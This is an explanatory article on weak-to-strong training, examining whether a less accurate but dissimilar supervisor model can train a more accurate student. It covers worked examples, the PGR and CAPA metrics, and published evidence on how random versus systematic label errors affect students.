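# Accuracy or dissimilarity in the choice of AI supervisors

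## When a less accurate supervisor could train a better student

Weak-to-strong training is a way of improving a capable machine-learning model by training it on the answers of a less capable one. The less capable model is called the supervisor, and the model that learns from it is called the student. The student is usually larger and has usually had more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of data. Although some of the supervisor's answers are wrong, the student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set out the standard form of the method at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They meant it as a stand-in for a future problem in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and could no longer check every answer.

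A supervisor can correct a student only where the two disagree. The most accurate supervisor available, though the obvious choice, can therefore make few corrections if its mistakes fall on the same questions as the student's. A less accurate supervisor that errs on different questions can make more corrections, but it also gives more wrong answers to questions the student already had right. Whether it could ever train a better student depends on how the student responds to each kind of disagreement.

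### The procedure and its usual score

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues take a dataset with correct answers and split it in half, keeping related questions (such as two about the same passage) on the same side. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the first half, which continues its training on correct answers to this one task. The supervisor then answers the questions in the other half, and its answers are the weak labels. The researchers fine-tune the large model on the weak labels and test it on further questions whose correct answers they hold. For comparison, they fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels and use its score as a ceiling. Two years later, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still described the same steps as the usual pipeline.

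The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the copy trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language benchmarks. Their students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

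PGR measures how far a student surpasses its own supervisor, but someone choosing between supervisors wants the highest final student accuracy. Two simpler differences are also easy to mistake for that goal. The gain over the initial student is the student's final accuracy minus its accuracy before training, and the gain over the supervisor is the student's final accuracy minus the supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports averages that illustrate these measures. The students began at 75.1%, with only a simple classifier fitted on top of the pretrained model. The supervisors were 4.1 points above that starting accuracy, the trained students 7.4 points above it, and the ceiling 11.2 points above it. The gain over the initial student was therefore 7.4 points, the gain over the supervisor 3.3 points, and the PGR of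 the averages about 0.46.

For one student on one task, ranking supervisors by the student's gain over its initial accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by its final accuracy, because the starting point is fixed. Across tasks the two measures can disagree, since a student that climbs from 55% to 75% gains more than one that climbs from 80% to 90% but ends up less accurate. The student's gain over its supervisor can mislead even when the student and task are fixed, because a bad supervisor is easy to outperform. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove an extreme version of this for the simplified case of a linear student that learns from a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels. The mixture whose labels the student improves on most can leave the student arbitrarily worse off than the best mixture would.

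PGR has the same problem, since the supervisor's accuracy appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It can also rank the less accurate of two students higher. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues trained two students on labels from the same supervisor, and the one with the higher PGR (57.8% against 41.5%) had the lower final accuracy (60.7% against 64.2%). *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the supervisor outperforms the ceiling, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found its variation across supervisors uninformative and used test accuracy instead. PGR also doesn't compare the student with a large model fine-tuned on a few correct labels, if they exist, without the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a ratio of errors to check whether that would have worked better.

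### Two supervisors for one student

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Before training, a student answers 750 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. Two supervisors are available to train it.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in total | 800 | 720 |
| Right where the student is wrong | 100 | 180 |
| Wrong where the student is right | 50 | 210 |
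| Wrong where the student is wrong too | 150 | 70 |

Supervisor A is eight points more accurate than B, which is less accurate than the student itself. A student that copied its supervisor on everything would end at 80% with A and 72% with B, but students don't copy everything. A student that always ended up on the right side of a disagreement would keep its 750 correct answers and add every good correction, reaching 85% with A and 93% with B.

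Real students fall somewhere in between. Let the trained student adopt a share g of the good corrections (supervisor right, student wrong) and a share h of the bad ones (supervisor wrong, student right). Assume that g and h are the same for both supervisors, and that the student keeps its answer wherever it already agrees with the supervisor. The number of right answers after training is then

with A: 750 + 100g − 50h

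with B: 750 + 180g − 210h

B makes 80 more good corrections than A and 160 more bad ones. It trains the better student when 80g > 160h, or g > 2h, meaning that the student is more than twice as likely to adopt a good correction as a bad one.

Two settings on either side of that line show how the scores behave. The PGR figures assume a ceiling of 90%.

| | g = 0.8, h = 0.2 | g = 0.6, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
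| Final accuracy with A | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| Final accuracy with B | 85.2% | 77.4% |
| Gain over supervisor A | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Gain over supervisor B | +13.2 | +5.4 |
| PGR with A | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| PGR with B | 0.73 | 0.30 |

When g is 0.6 and h is 0.4, A trains the better student. But B has the larger gain over the supervisor and the higher PGR, so anyone who chose by either score would pick the wrong supervisor.

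The factor of 2 is specific to these counts. In general, the threshold is the number of extra bad corrections divided by the number of extra good ones. A less accurate supervisor makes more extra bad corrections than extra good ones, so the threshold is always above 1. A student that cannot tell good corrections from bad, with g equal to h, therefore always does better with the more accurate supervisor. The threshold's distance above 1 depends on how much accuracy the trainer gives up. If B made 150 bad corrections instead of 210, it would score 78%, and g would only have to exceed 1.25h.

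Goel and colleagues report results that give rough values for g and h. They sorted test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a copy of the student fine-tuned on correct labels was right. Where only the supervisor was right, the student trained on weak labels answered correctly 42.2% of the time. Where only the copy was right, that student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, and so repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1% of the time. Taking 42.2% as g and 28.1% as h gives a ratio of about 1.5, and the ratio is between roughly 1.4 and 1.6 for each of their twelve pairs of models. The results also fit fairly well with the assumption that students keep their answers where they agree with the supervisor. The trained student was right on about 97% of the questions that the supervisor and the copy both got right, and on about 12% of those they both got wrong.

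With those values, A trains the better student, at 77.8% against 76.7%. The milder version of B, which is 78% accurate, would beat A by training a student to 78.4%. These results are weak evidence, because the comparison copy had already seen correct labels, so its right answers are not those of the student before training, and a supervisor like B might not produce the same g and h. Goel and colleagues tried three further supervisor models and found that the student got worse on some tasks. They traced this to supervisors less accurate than the initial student, as B is, and dropped those models from the analysis. In the constructed example, B makes the student worse whenever g is less than about 1.17h, whereas A still helps as long as g is more than half of h.

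### Why good corrections might stick better than bad ones

The case for a high g and a low h starts with pretraining, which gives a large model representations of much of what a task requires, even if the model does not yet use them for the task. Training can then work by elicitation, which brings out knowledge the student already has without adding more. Labels are easy to learn if they fit a pattern the student already represents and hard to learn otherwise. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and draw on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture.

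Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain more exactly why a student might not learn its supervisor's wrong labels. Suppose that questions with wrong labels have many close neighbours, such as paraphrases, with right labels, and that the student mostly gives neighbours the same answer. To reproduce one wrong label, the student would then have to contradict many right ones, which would raise its training error. It would therefore fit the labels best overall by answering the mislabelled questions correctly.

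Experiments support this. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although larger students have more capacity to memorise them. They also added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. Students trained with this term copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Goel and colleagues used the same term, so their ratio of 1.5 already includes its benefit.

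Without such a term, however, the training objective rewards agreement with the supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, with g and h both at 1. Their students did copy some errors. Agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the two share mistakes. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did without fine-tuning.

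Which of a supervisor's errors the student learns depends on what the student can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a supervisor's mistakes affect the student's test performance when the student's main features can express them. A student with richer representations can therefore be better at learning both the task and certain mistakes. Lang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that works only from which words occur can put all its weight on those two, match every label, and learn nothing beyond the rule. A classifier built on pretrained sentence representations and trained on the same labels improves on the rule.

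The length of training also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network with ample data and find that it corrects wrong labels early in training, but that further training can undo the correction. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in language models. Stopping at the best moment, which they could identify only by looking at the correct answers, raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. So g and h can change during training, and the same student with supervisor B might be above the line g = 2h halfway through and below it at the end.

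### What makes a supervisor different

The reason B disagrees with the student has a large effect on g and h, but the counts in the table don't show it. B may have complementary knowledge, meaning that it is right where the student is wrong, for a reason the student can learn. Suppose the questions are medical and B's training covered pharmacology but the student's did not. Many of B's 180 good corrections would then concern drugs and follow a common pattern, which the student could apply to drug questions it has never seen.

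B may also err by a different rule. Suppose it tends to answer "yes" to long questions, regardless of what they ask. B and the student then get different questions wrong, so they look dissimilar. But a rule about length is very easy to learn, so the student picks it up and h rises. When Burns and colleagues built sets of labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of error, the resulting students differed widely.

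Or B may just be noisy. If each answer on a perfect answer sheet is flipped with a probability of 28%, the result on average gets 720 questions right, corrects 180 of the student's 250 mistakes and contradicts 210 of its 750 right answers, which are exactly B's numbers. Random flips follow no rule that a student could learn, so with enough data it may recover much of the original answer sheet. A real supervisor has no perfect answer sheet underneath, but random flips can make it look more complementary to the student even though they only damage its labels. Flipping about 133 of supervisor A's 1,000 answers at random lowers its accuracy to 72%, the same as B's. It also raises the number of questions A gets right where the student is wrong from 100 to about 107, because on a yes/no question a flipped mistake is a correct answer. A's measured error overlap with the student falls as well, on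 a score such as CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which is 0 for independent models).

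## Measured error overlap and training gains in twelve model pairs

Goel and colleagues devised CAPA to test whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They measured how much the supervisor's and student's errors overlapped, trained the student on the supervisor's labels, and compared overlap with gain across 15 language tasks. Students gained most on the tasks where this overlap was smallest. This is the main experimental evidence that dissimilarity is useful in a supervisor. But the researchers compared results across tasks, while someone choosing a supervisor has to compare several candidates for one task.

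### How CAPA is calculated

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. It rises with accuracy even when the models' errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will match on 82% of questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). At 60% accuracy they will match on only 52%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people, corrected for this with a score called error consistency:

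error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. Independent models score 0, and models that are right and wrong on exactly the same questions score 1. A negative score means the models agree less often than independent models would. Despite its name, the score counts shared right answers as well as shared errors.

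Supervisors A and B from the constructed example show how the arithmetic works. The student and A are both right on 700 of the 1,000 questions and both wrong on 150, so their observed agreement is 0.85. Their chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, and the score is

(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

The student and B are both right on 540 questions and both wrong on 70, which gives an observed agreement of 0.61. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28, which is also 0.61, so B scores exactly 0.

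CAPA changes error consistency in two ways. If two models choose different wrong options on a multiple-choice question, error consistency counts that as agreement, but CAPA counts it as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. It calculates how likely the two answers would be to match if each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose one model puts 49% on "yes" for a yes-or-no question and another puts 51% on it. Their top answers differ although their predictions are almost identical, and the chance of a match is about 0.50. If the first model put 99% on "yes" instead, the top answers would match although one model is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing. The chance of a match would then be about 0.51.

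For one question, this is the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same option. Averaging over all questions gives the observed agreement. Chance agreement becomes

p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1))

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers coincide when every wrong option is equally likely. CAPA then puts the new observed and chance agreement into the same ratio as before. A yes/no question has only one wrong option, so the factor is 1. If each model also puts all its probability on its top answer, CAPA equals error consistency, and so 0.57 and 0 are the CAPA values of A and B.

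CAPA uses probabilities, so hesitant models look dissimilar. Two models that give the same answer to every question and are right 75% of the time have a CAPA of only about 0.16 if one is always certain and the other always puts 60% on its answer. A student that has not yet been fine-tuned may well be hesitant, which would lower its measured overlap with every supervisor. Goel and colleagues found much the same trend when they repeated the analysis with plain error consistency, so this probably made little difference to the training results.

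### The training experiment

The students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. The results cover four supervisors between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and phi-2. Every supervisor trained every student on each of 15 tasks, for a total of 12 pairs and 180 runs. The tasks included reading comprehension, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and predicting how people behave in social situations. Goel and colleagues turned the multiple-choice tasks into two-way decisions by keeping the correct option and one wrong option chosen at random.

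For each task, they used up to 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions and 5,000 test questions. They followed the procedure of Burns and colleagues, and used the validation questions to measure the overlap between the fine-tuned supervisor and the student before weak-to-strong training. CAPA can therefore be calculated before that training, which is necessary if it is to be used for choosing supervisors. The calculation requires correct answers to the validation questions, because CAPA adjusts for chance agreement, which depends on each model's accuracy.

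The correlation between CAPA and the gain over the initial student was −0.85, so overlap accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains in a straight-line fit. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, which varies by task, the correlation weakened to −0.35, with a p-value below 0.01. Overlap then accounts for about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

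The students gained 7.4 points on average, compared with 11.2 for copies trained on correct labels. Goel and colleagues argue that 11.2 is too low to be a ceiling, because the supervisor gets some questions right that the copy gets wrong. They propose a higher ceiling, which counts a question as answered correctly if either the supervisor or the copy is right. That ceiling is 89.2% accuracy, 14.1 points above the students' starting accuracy.

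On a yes/no question, however, the higher ceiling also includes lucky guesses, so it doesn't measure complementary knowledge. The copy is wrong on 13.7% of questions. A supervisor that flipped a coin would be right on about half of those, which would raise the ceiling to about 18 points above the starting accuracy, higher than the real supervisors raised it. To reach either ceiling, a student would also have to know which model was right every time the two disagreed.

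### Which answers the students took from their supervisors

To separate elicitation from complementary knowledge, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the supervisor and a copy of the student answered them correctly. They trained the copy on correct labels for the same half of the data as the supervisor, so neither had seen the questions that the student trained on. The shares in the table follow from the average accuracies of the two models and the proposed ceiling.

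| Who was right | Share of test questions | Trained student right on test questions | Trained student right on its training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42% | 59% |
| Only the copy | 10.0% | 72% | 56% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12% | 9% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the student's right answers in the "only the copy" row to elicitation, since the supervisor's labels were wrong there. They attribute those in the "only the supervisor" row to complementary knowledge, since even correct labels had not taught the copy to answer those questions. By that reading, complementary knowledge contributed noticeably to the gains, but the "only the supervisor" row covers just 2.9% of the questions. The student got 42% of these right, which adds about 1.2 points to its accuracy, while the "only the copy" row adds about 7.2 points. The comparison may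 understate what a supervisor can teach, because the copy has already learned from several thousand correct labels and the student has not.

The 42% also needs a baseline. Some of the copy's errors depend on which half of the data it was trained on. Goel and colleagues found that training on the other half, again with correct labels, changed about 10 or 11% of predictions. If the two versions are equally accurate, half of those changes must turn a wrong answer into a right one. That would correct 5 to 5.5 of the copy's 13.7 points of error, or 36 to 40% of its mistakes. A second copy, trained without a weak supervisor, might therefore correct almost as large a share as the student did in the row where only the supervisor was right. It might do even better in that row, because questions a small model can answer are probably easier than the rest.

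This baseline may be too high. The table implies that the trained student and the copy disagree on only about 7% of test questions, and it would be strange if a student trained on flawed labels agreed with the copy more often than a second copy did. The table gives averages over tasks of different difficulty, though. The figure of 10 or 11% may also partly reflect the small models, which Goel and colleagues retrained too. They used that figure only to explain why students were sometimes right where both other models were wrong. They could settle this by training a second copy on correct labels for the student's half of the data and reporting its accuracy in each row.

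The student's answers to its training questions suggest that good corrections carry over to new questions slightly better than bad ones. During training, the student adopted 59% of the good corrections and 44% of the bad ones, measured against the copy. On test questions, it adopted 42% and 28%. The adoption rate fell by a little over a quarter for good corrections and a little over a third for bad ones. Goel and colleagues describe this as the student falling back on what it already knew on unfamiliar questions. The difference is in the direction that would favor a dissimilar supervisor, but it is small, and the missing baseline affects the test rates.

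### Why the tasks could produce the correlation

When Goel and colleagues coloured their results by task, they saw that the overlap between two models depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. The correlation of −0.85 therefore mainly shows which tasks benefit from weak-to-strong training. That is useful because Burns and colleagues had left open why gains vary so much from task to task. But it doesn't show that switching to a less similar supervisor would help on any of these tasks.

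Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if no supervisor had any complementary knowledge. A student that guesses at random has a CAPA of about 0 with every supervisor, because its guesses are unrelated to the supervisor's answers, and it has the most to gain from training. On a task that the student already does well, it has less to gain, and most of its remaining mistakes may be on hard questions that the supervisor also gets wrong, which would raise CAPA. Plotting gain against CAPA across such tasks would then give a downward slope.

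Error consistency also cannot be high when one model is much more accurate than the other, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper notes that its analysis extends to the variant that Goel and colleagues use. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and a student 55% of the time. They can both be right or both be wrong on at most 75% of questions, and would be on 53% by chance, so their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.47. For a student at 78%, the limit is about 0.94. A less accurate student therefore looks less similar to the supervisor partly because of its lower accuracy, which also leaves it more to learn.

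Controlling for the accuracy gap removes some but not all of this effect. A student at 55% with a supervisor at 60% has the same gap as a student at 85% with a supervisor at 90%, but three times as much room to improve. Controlling for the student's starting accuracy as well would make the −0.35 more informative. CAPA values are also hard to compare between tasks. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that equal agreement scores can correspond to very different underlying correlations when the models' accuracy differs.

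The p-value may overstate the evidence because the 180 runs are not independent. The twelve pairs on a given task share the same questions and have similar overlaps. If each of the 15 tasks counted as a single observation, a correlation that controls for one variable would have to exceed about 0.53 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so a value of −0.35 would not be significant.

Goel and colleagues dropped three supervisors, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, because they made some students worse. In the remaining analysis, the average supervisor is more accurate than the initial student on every task, so the correlation gives no evidence about supervisors that start out less accurate than their students. If the excluded supervisors also had low CAPA, their results would have counted against the trend, because low overlap would have accompanied a loss of student accuracy.

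Goel and colleagues say that they have established only a correlation. To test for causation, they would need a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

### How much accuracy dissimilarity could be worth

Suppose that dissimilarity does cause larger gains. The shares g and h, which describe how often a student adopts good and bad corrections, then give an exchange rate between accuracy and disagreement. Let D be the share of questions on which supervisor and student disagree, and let d be the supervisor's accuracy minus the student's. Good corrections make up (D + d)/2 of all questions and bad ones (D − d)/2, so

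gain over the initial student = ½ × [(g − h) × D + (g + h) × d]

If g is greater than h, more disagreement helps at any given level of supervisor accuracy. On yes/no questions, D equals (1 − CAPA) × (1 − chance agreement) when CAPA uses only the top answers, so a lower CAPA means more disagreement between models of the same accuracy.

With the rough values from Goel and colleagues' test results (g = 0.422 and h = 0.281), one point of supervisor accuracy helps the student about as much as five points of disagreement. Their twelve pairs give rates between about four and six. Supervisor B is eight points less accurate than A, so to match A it would need to disagree with the student on 40 more questions in every hundred, but it disagrees on only 24 more. A supervisor as accurate as A but with a CAPA of 0 would disagree with the student on 35% of questions instead of 15%, and the student would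 finish at 79.2% instead of 77.8%. Removing all the measured overlap would therefore add 1.4 points to the student's accuracy, about as much as raising the supervisor's accuracy by four points.

However, these values of g and h cannot explain the students' gains. The supervisors were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the initial students. Even if the supervisors' and students' errors had been independent on every task, they would have disagreed on at most about 35% of questions. The formula would then give a gain of at most 3.9 points, but the students gained 7.4. One possible reason is that a student before training is more selective about corrections than the comparison with a fine-tuned copy suggests. If h is still 0.281 and the errors are independent, g has to be about 0.60 to produce the observed gain. That is just over twice h, the point at which B starts to train a better student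 than A. If the models' errors overlap at all, g has to be even higher.

The other possibility is that students also improved on questions that both they and their supervisors had got wrong. Elicitation could cause this by bringing out knowledge that helps across the whole task, whichever supervisor provides the labels. In that case g and h could be as low as the test results suggest, and A would remain the better choice. The published averages fit either explanation, so we can't use them to choose between A and B.

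### Comparing supervisors of the same student

The results for individual pairs allow a limited comparison between supervisors. Each cell below shows the share of good corrections that the student adopted on test questions, followed by the share of bad corrections it adopted. Both shares are measured against the fine-tuned copy and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Supervisor | Student: Gemma 2 9B | Student: Qwen2.5 7B | Student: Llama 3.1 8B |
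|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.2% / 29.0% | 34.9% / 25.0% | 40.1% / 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.1% / 30.6% | 36.9% / 26.7% | 39.6% / 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% / 29.0% | 36.2% / 22.8% | 41.7% / 26.6% |
| phi-2 | 50.2% / 32.1% | 44.2% / 28.9% | 44.2% / 31.0% |

All three students adopted a larger share of both good and bad corrections from phi-2 than from any other supervisor. There is no consistent penalty for using a supervisor from the student's own model family. The Qwen student's ratio of good to bad adoption is lowest with the Qwen supervisor, while the Llama student's is highest with the Llama supervisor. These shares don't account for how many good and bad corrections each supervisor makes, so they don't show which supervisor trained the most accurate student.

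The existing 180 runs allow a direct test. They contain 45 combinations of one student and one task, each with four supervisors. Ranking the four by final student accuracy within each combination would show whether a less accurate but less similar supervisor ever produced the more accurate student, without distortion from differences between tasks. The test might be weak, since the supervisors' overlaps with a student differ little within a task and small differences in CAPA are hard to measure. In simulations, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. With 1,000 validation questions, supervisor A's score of 0.57 would have a margin of error of about ±0.06. That is precise enough to separate A from B, but a supervisor at 0.50 might not differ from A.

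*Corroborative Learning* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison because it relates complementarity before training to gains for several model pairs on the same task, CrossRE. It finds that gains depend on which models are paired and which of the two is learning. But the models train each other, and the comparison covers only six pairs and averages both partners' gains. These limits mean it can't show which supervisor would be best for a particular student.

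Some evidence favours accuracy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) built a method that learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while it trains the student. It gave more weight to the more accurate ones. But a supervisor that gets little weight in a mixture could still train a good student on its own. *Accuracy Is Not Value* also cautions that neither a supervisor's raw errors nor its agreement with other models generally reveals which errors the student will inherit.

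Goel and colleagues trained models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones. In a separate analysis of 130 language models, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that dissimilar supervisors will become harder to find as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among more than 350 models, even between models from different companies with different architectures. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

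## Random mistakes, systematic mistakes and the filtering of weak labels

A low error overlap can come from random labels as well as from knowledge the student lacks. If each of supervisor A's 1,000 labels flips with a probability of 10%, its counts change on average like this:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Supervisor A | A with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right in total | 800 | 740 |
| Right where the student is wrong | 100 | 105 |
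| Wrong where the student is right | 50 | 115 |
| Wrong where the student is wrong too | 150 | 145 |
| CAPA with the student | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The noisy version of A looks more complementary to the student by two measures, though the noise adds no knowledge. It makes 105 good corrections instead of 100, because the flips spoil 10 of the original ones but fix 15 mistakes that A shared with the student. Its CAPA also falls, even though CAPA adjusts for accuracy, because flips unrelated to the student's errors pull the score towards 0.

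Noise also makes the supervisor easier to outperform. If the student learns none of the flips and finishes at 82% with either version of A, the noise raises its gain over the supervisor from 2 points to 8, and its PGR from 0.20 to 0.50 with a ceiling of 90%, without making the student more accurate. If the student instead adopted the flipped labels as readily as A's other labels, the noisy version would train the better student only if g were more than 13 times h, because the noise adds 65 bad corrections and only five good ones.

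### Equal accuracy, different errors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters when the number of errors stays the same. They used a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family to turn science questions from the SciQ dataset into lists of numerical features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first few features. The student was also a linear classifier but used all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

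Students trained on these labels hardly improved on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues then made a second set of labels by flipping correct answers at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on this set became far more accurate than their labels.

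Their third test comes closest to the noisy version of A. They randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy ended up close to that of the supervisor before the flips, because the student had averaged out the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. A noisy supervisor of this kind may do little damage, but its noise adds no information to the original labels.

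Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on correct labels into which they had introduced as many errors as a real weak supervisor had made. In some sets they flipped labels at random, and in others they flipped the labels of the longest or shortest questions. In further sets they chose the questions on which a copy of the student, fine-tuned on correct labels, was least confident, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence. The students' results again varied widely. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, but with errors on the longest questions they overfitted to the wrong labels much faster than they did with a real supervisor's mistakes.

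Errors that a student can easily simulate do more harm than random ones. By learning a rule such as "reverse the answer if the question is long", the student can match many wrong labels at once, and the rule carries over to new questions. It can match random flips only by memorising them one at a time, and memorising one does little to help it predict the next.

In an extreme version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding to each question a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the training term that rewards students for confidence in their own predictions.

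Burns and colleagues deliberately added noise to real weak labels, which the results above suggest might make a supervisor's systematic mistakes harder to copy. The students matched the labels less closely, especially early in training, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

The good results from training on correct answers, some flipped at random, are also weak evidence about real supervisors, whose labels contain misconceptions as well as noise. Burns and colleagues warned that random noise is a poor model of human error.

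Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran a newer comparison of random and systematic mistakes at equal error rates. They fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses between named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A large language model had written all 2,818 training examples and their labels. With the original labels, Laya reached 86.9% accuracy. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing the same share with the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, about as much as training on only a fifth of the examples.

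Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. They also used the test questions to find out which options the models confused, which may exaggerate the difference. No condition consistently replaced each right option with the same randomly chosen wrong one, so the harm could come from the errors' consistency, their plausibility, or both.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on longer and longer additions using answers the models had produced themselves, so the supervisor was as similar to the student as possible. These models did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy, which counts against a supervisor that shares the student's errors. But the corrupted answers were again made by adding noise to the truth, not by another model,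 so the result doesn't show that a different model would have been a better supervisor.

### When random errors average out

Random errors cancel only if the student treats several questions alike. Suppose it sorts similar questions into groups of five and gives each group its most common label. If all the questions in a group have the same right answer and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the most common label is wrong in fewer than 1% of groups. At a flip rate of 40%, it is wrong in about 32% of groups of five and 15% of groups of 25. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so adding more doesn't help.

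Extra examples strengthen a systematic mistake instead of diluting it. If the supervisor misunderstands what the five questions have in common, all five labels are wrong, and the student learns the wrong answer with more certainty.

Averaging also fails if the student fits every label separately. A large model can memorise flipped labels, particularly if it trains for many passes over a small dataset. Theoretical guarantees also depend on the number of examples. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove a bound on the student's error in which the penalty for limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the penalty takes 16 times as many examples.

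Khan and Misri's dataset was small enough for random errors to matter. At an error rate of 10%, they detected no change in accuracy, although their margin of error allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points. At 40%, accuracy fell by 8.7 points. A supervisor that makes random errors could therefore be almost as good as one that makes none, or much worse, depending on how many labels it supplies and how noisy they are.

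There is more evidence from reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and an automatic checker rewards those it accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down, though they can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. In a simple model, the strength of the learning signal is

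1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If 10% of rewards flip in each direction, 80% of the signal remains. At 50% none remains, and above 50% the student learns the opposite of what it should.

Not every student follows this formula. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with flips on 30% of the questions, a rate at which the formula predicts only slower learning. The same noisy supervisor could therefore be nearly harmless to one student and useless for another.

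Students can tolerate even more noise when the answers are open-ended. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training still worked well with random wrong answers to 60% of the mathematics problems. A student will rarely produce the particular wrong number in the answer key, so most of these problems probably give it no reward and teach it nothing false. With 90% wrong answers, about 120 correct answers remained, but the student did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

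The wrong answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) were more dangerous because they were mistakes the model itself had made. A student is likely to repeat such answers and be rewarded for them. None of the five modified training algorithms tested did significantly better than the standard one on the noisy data.

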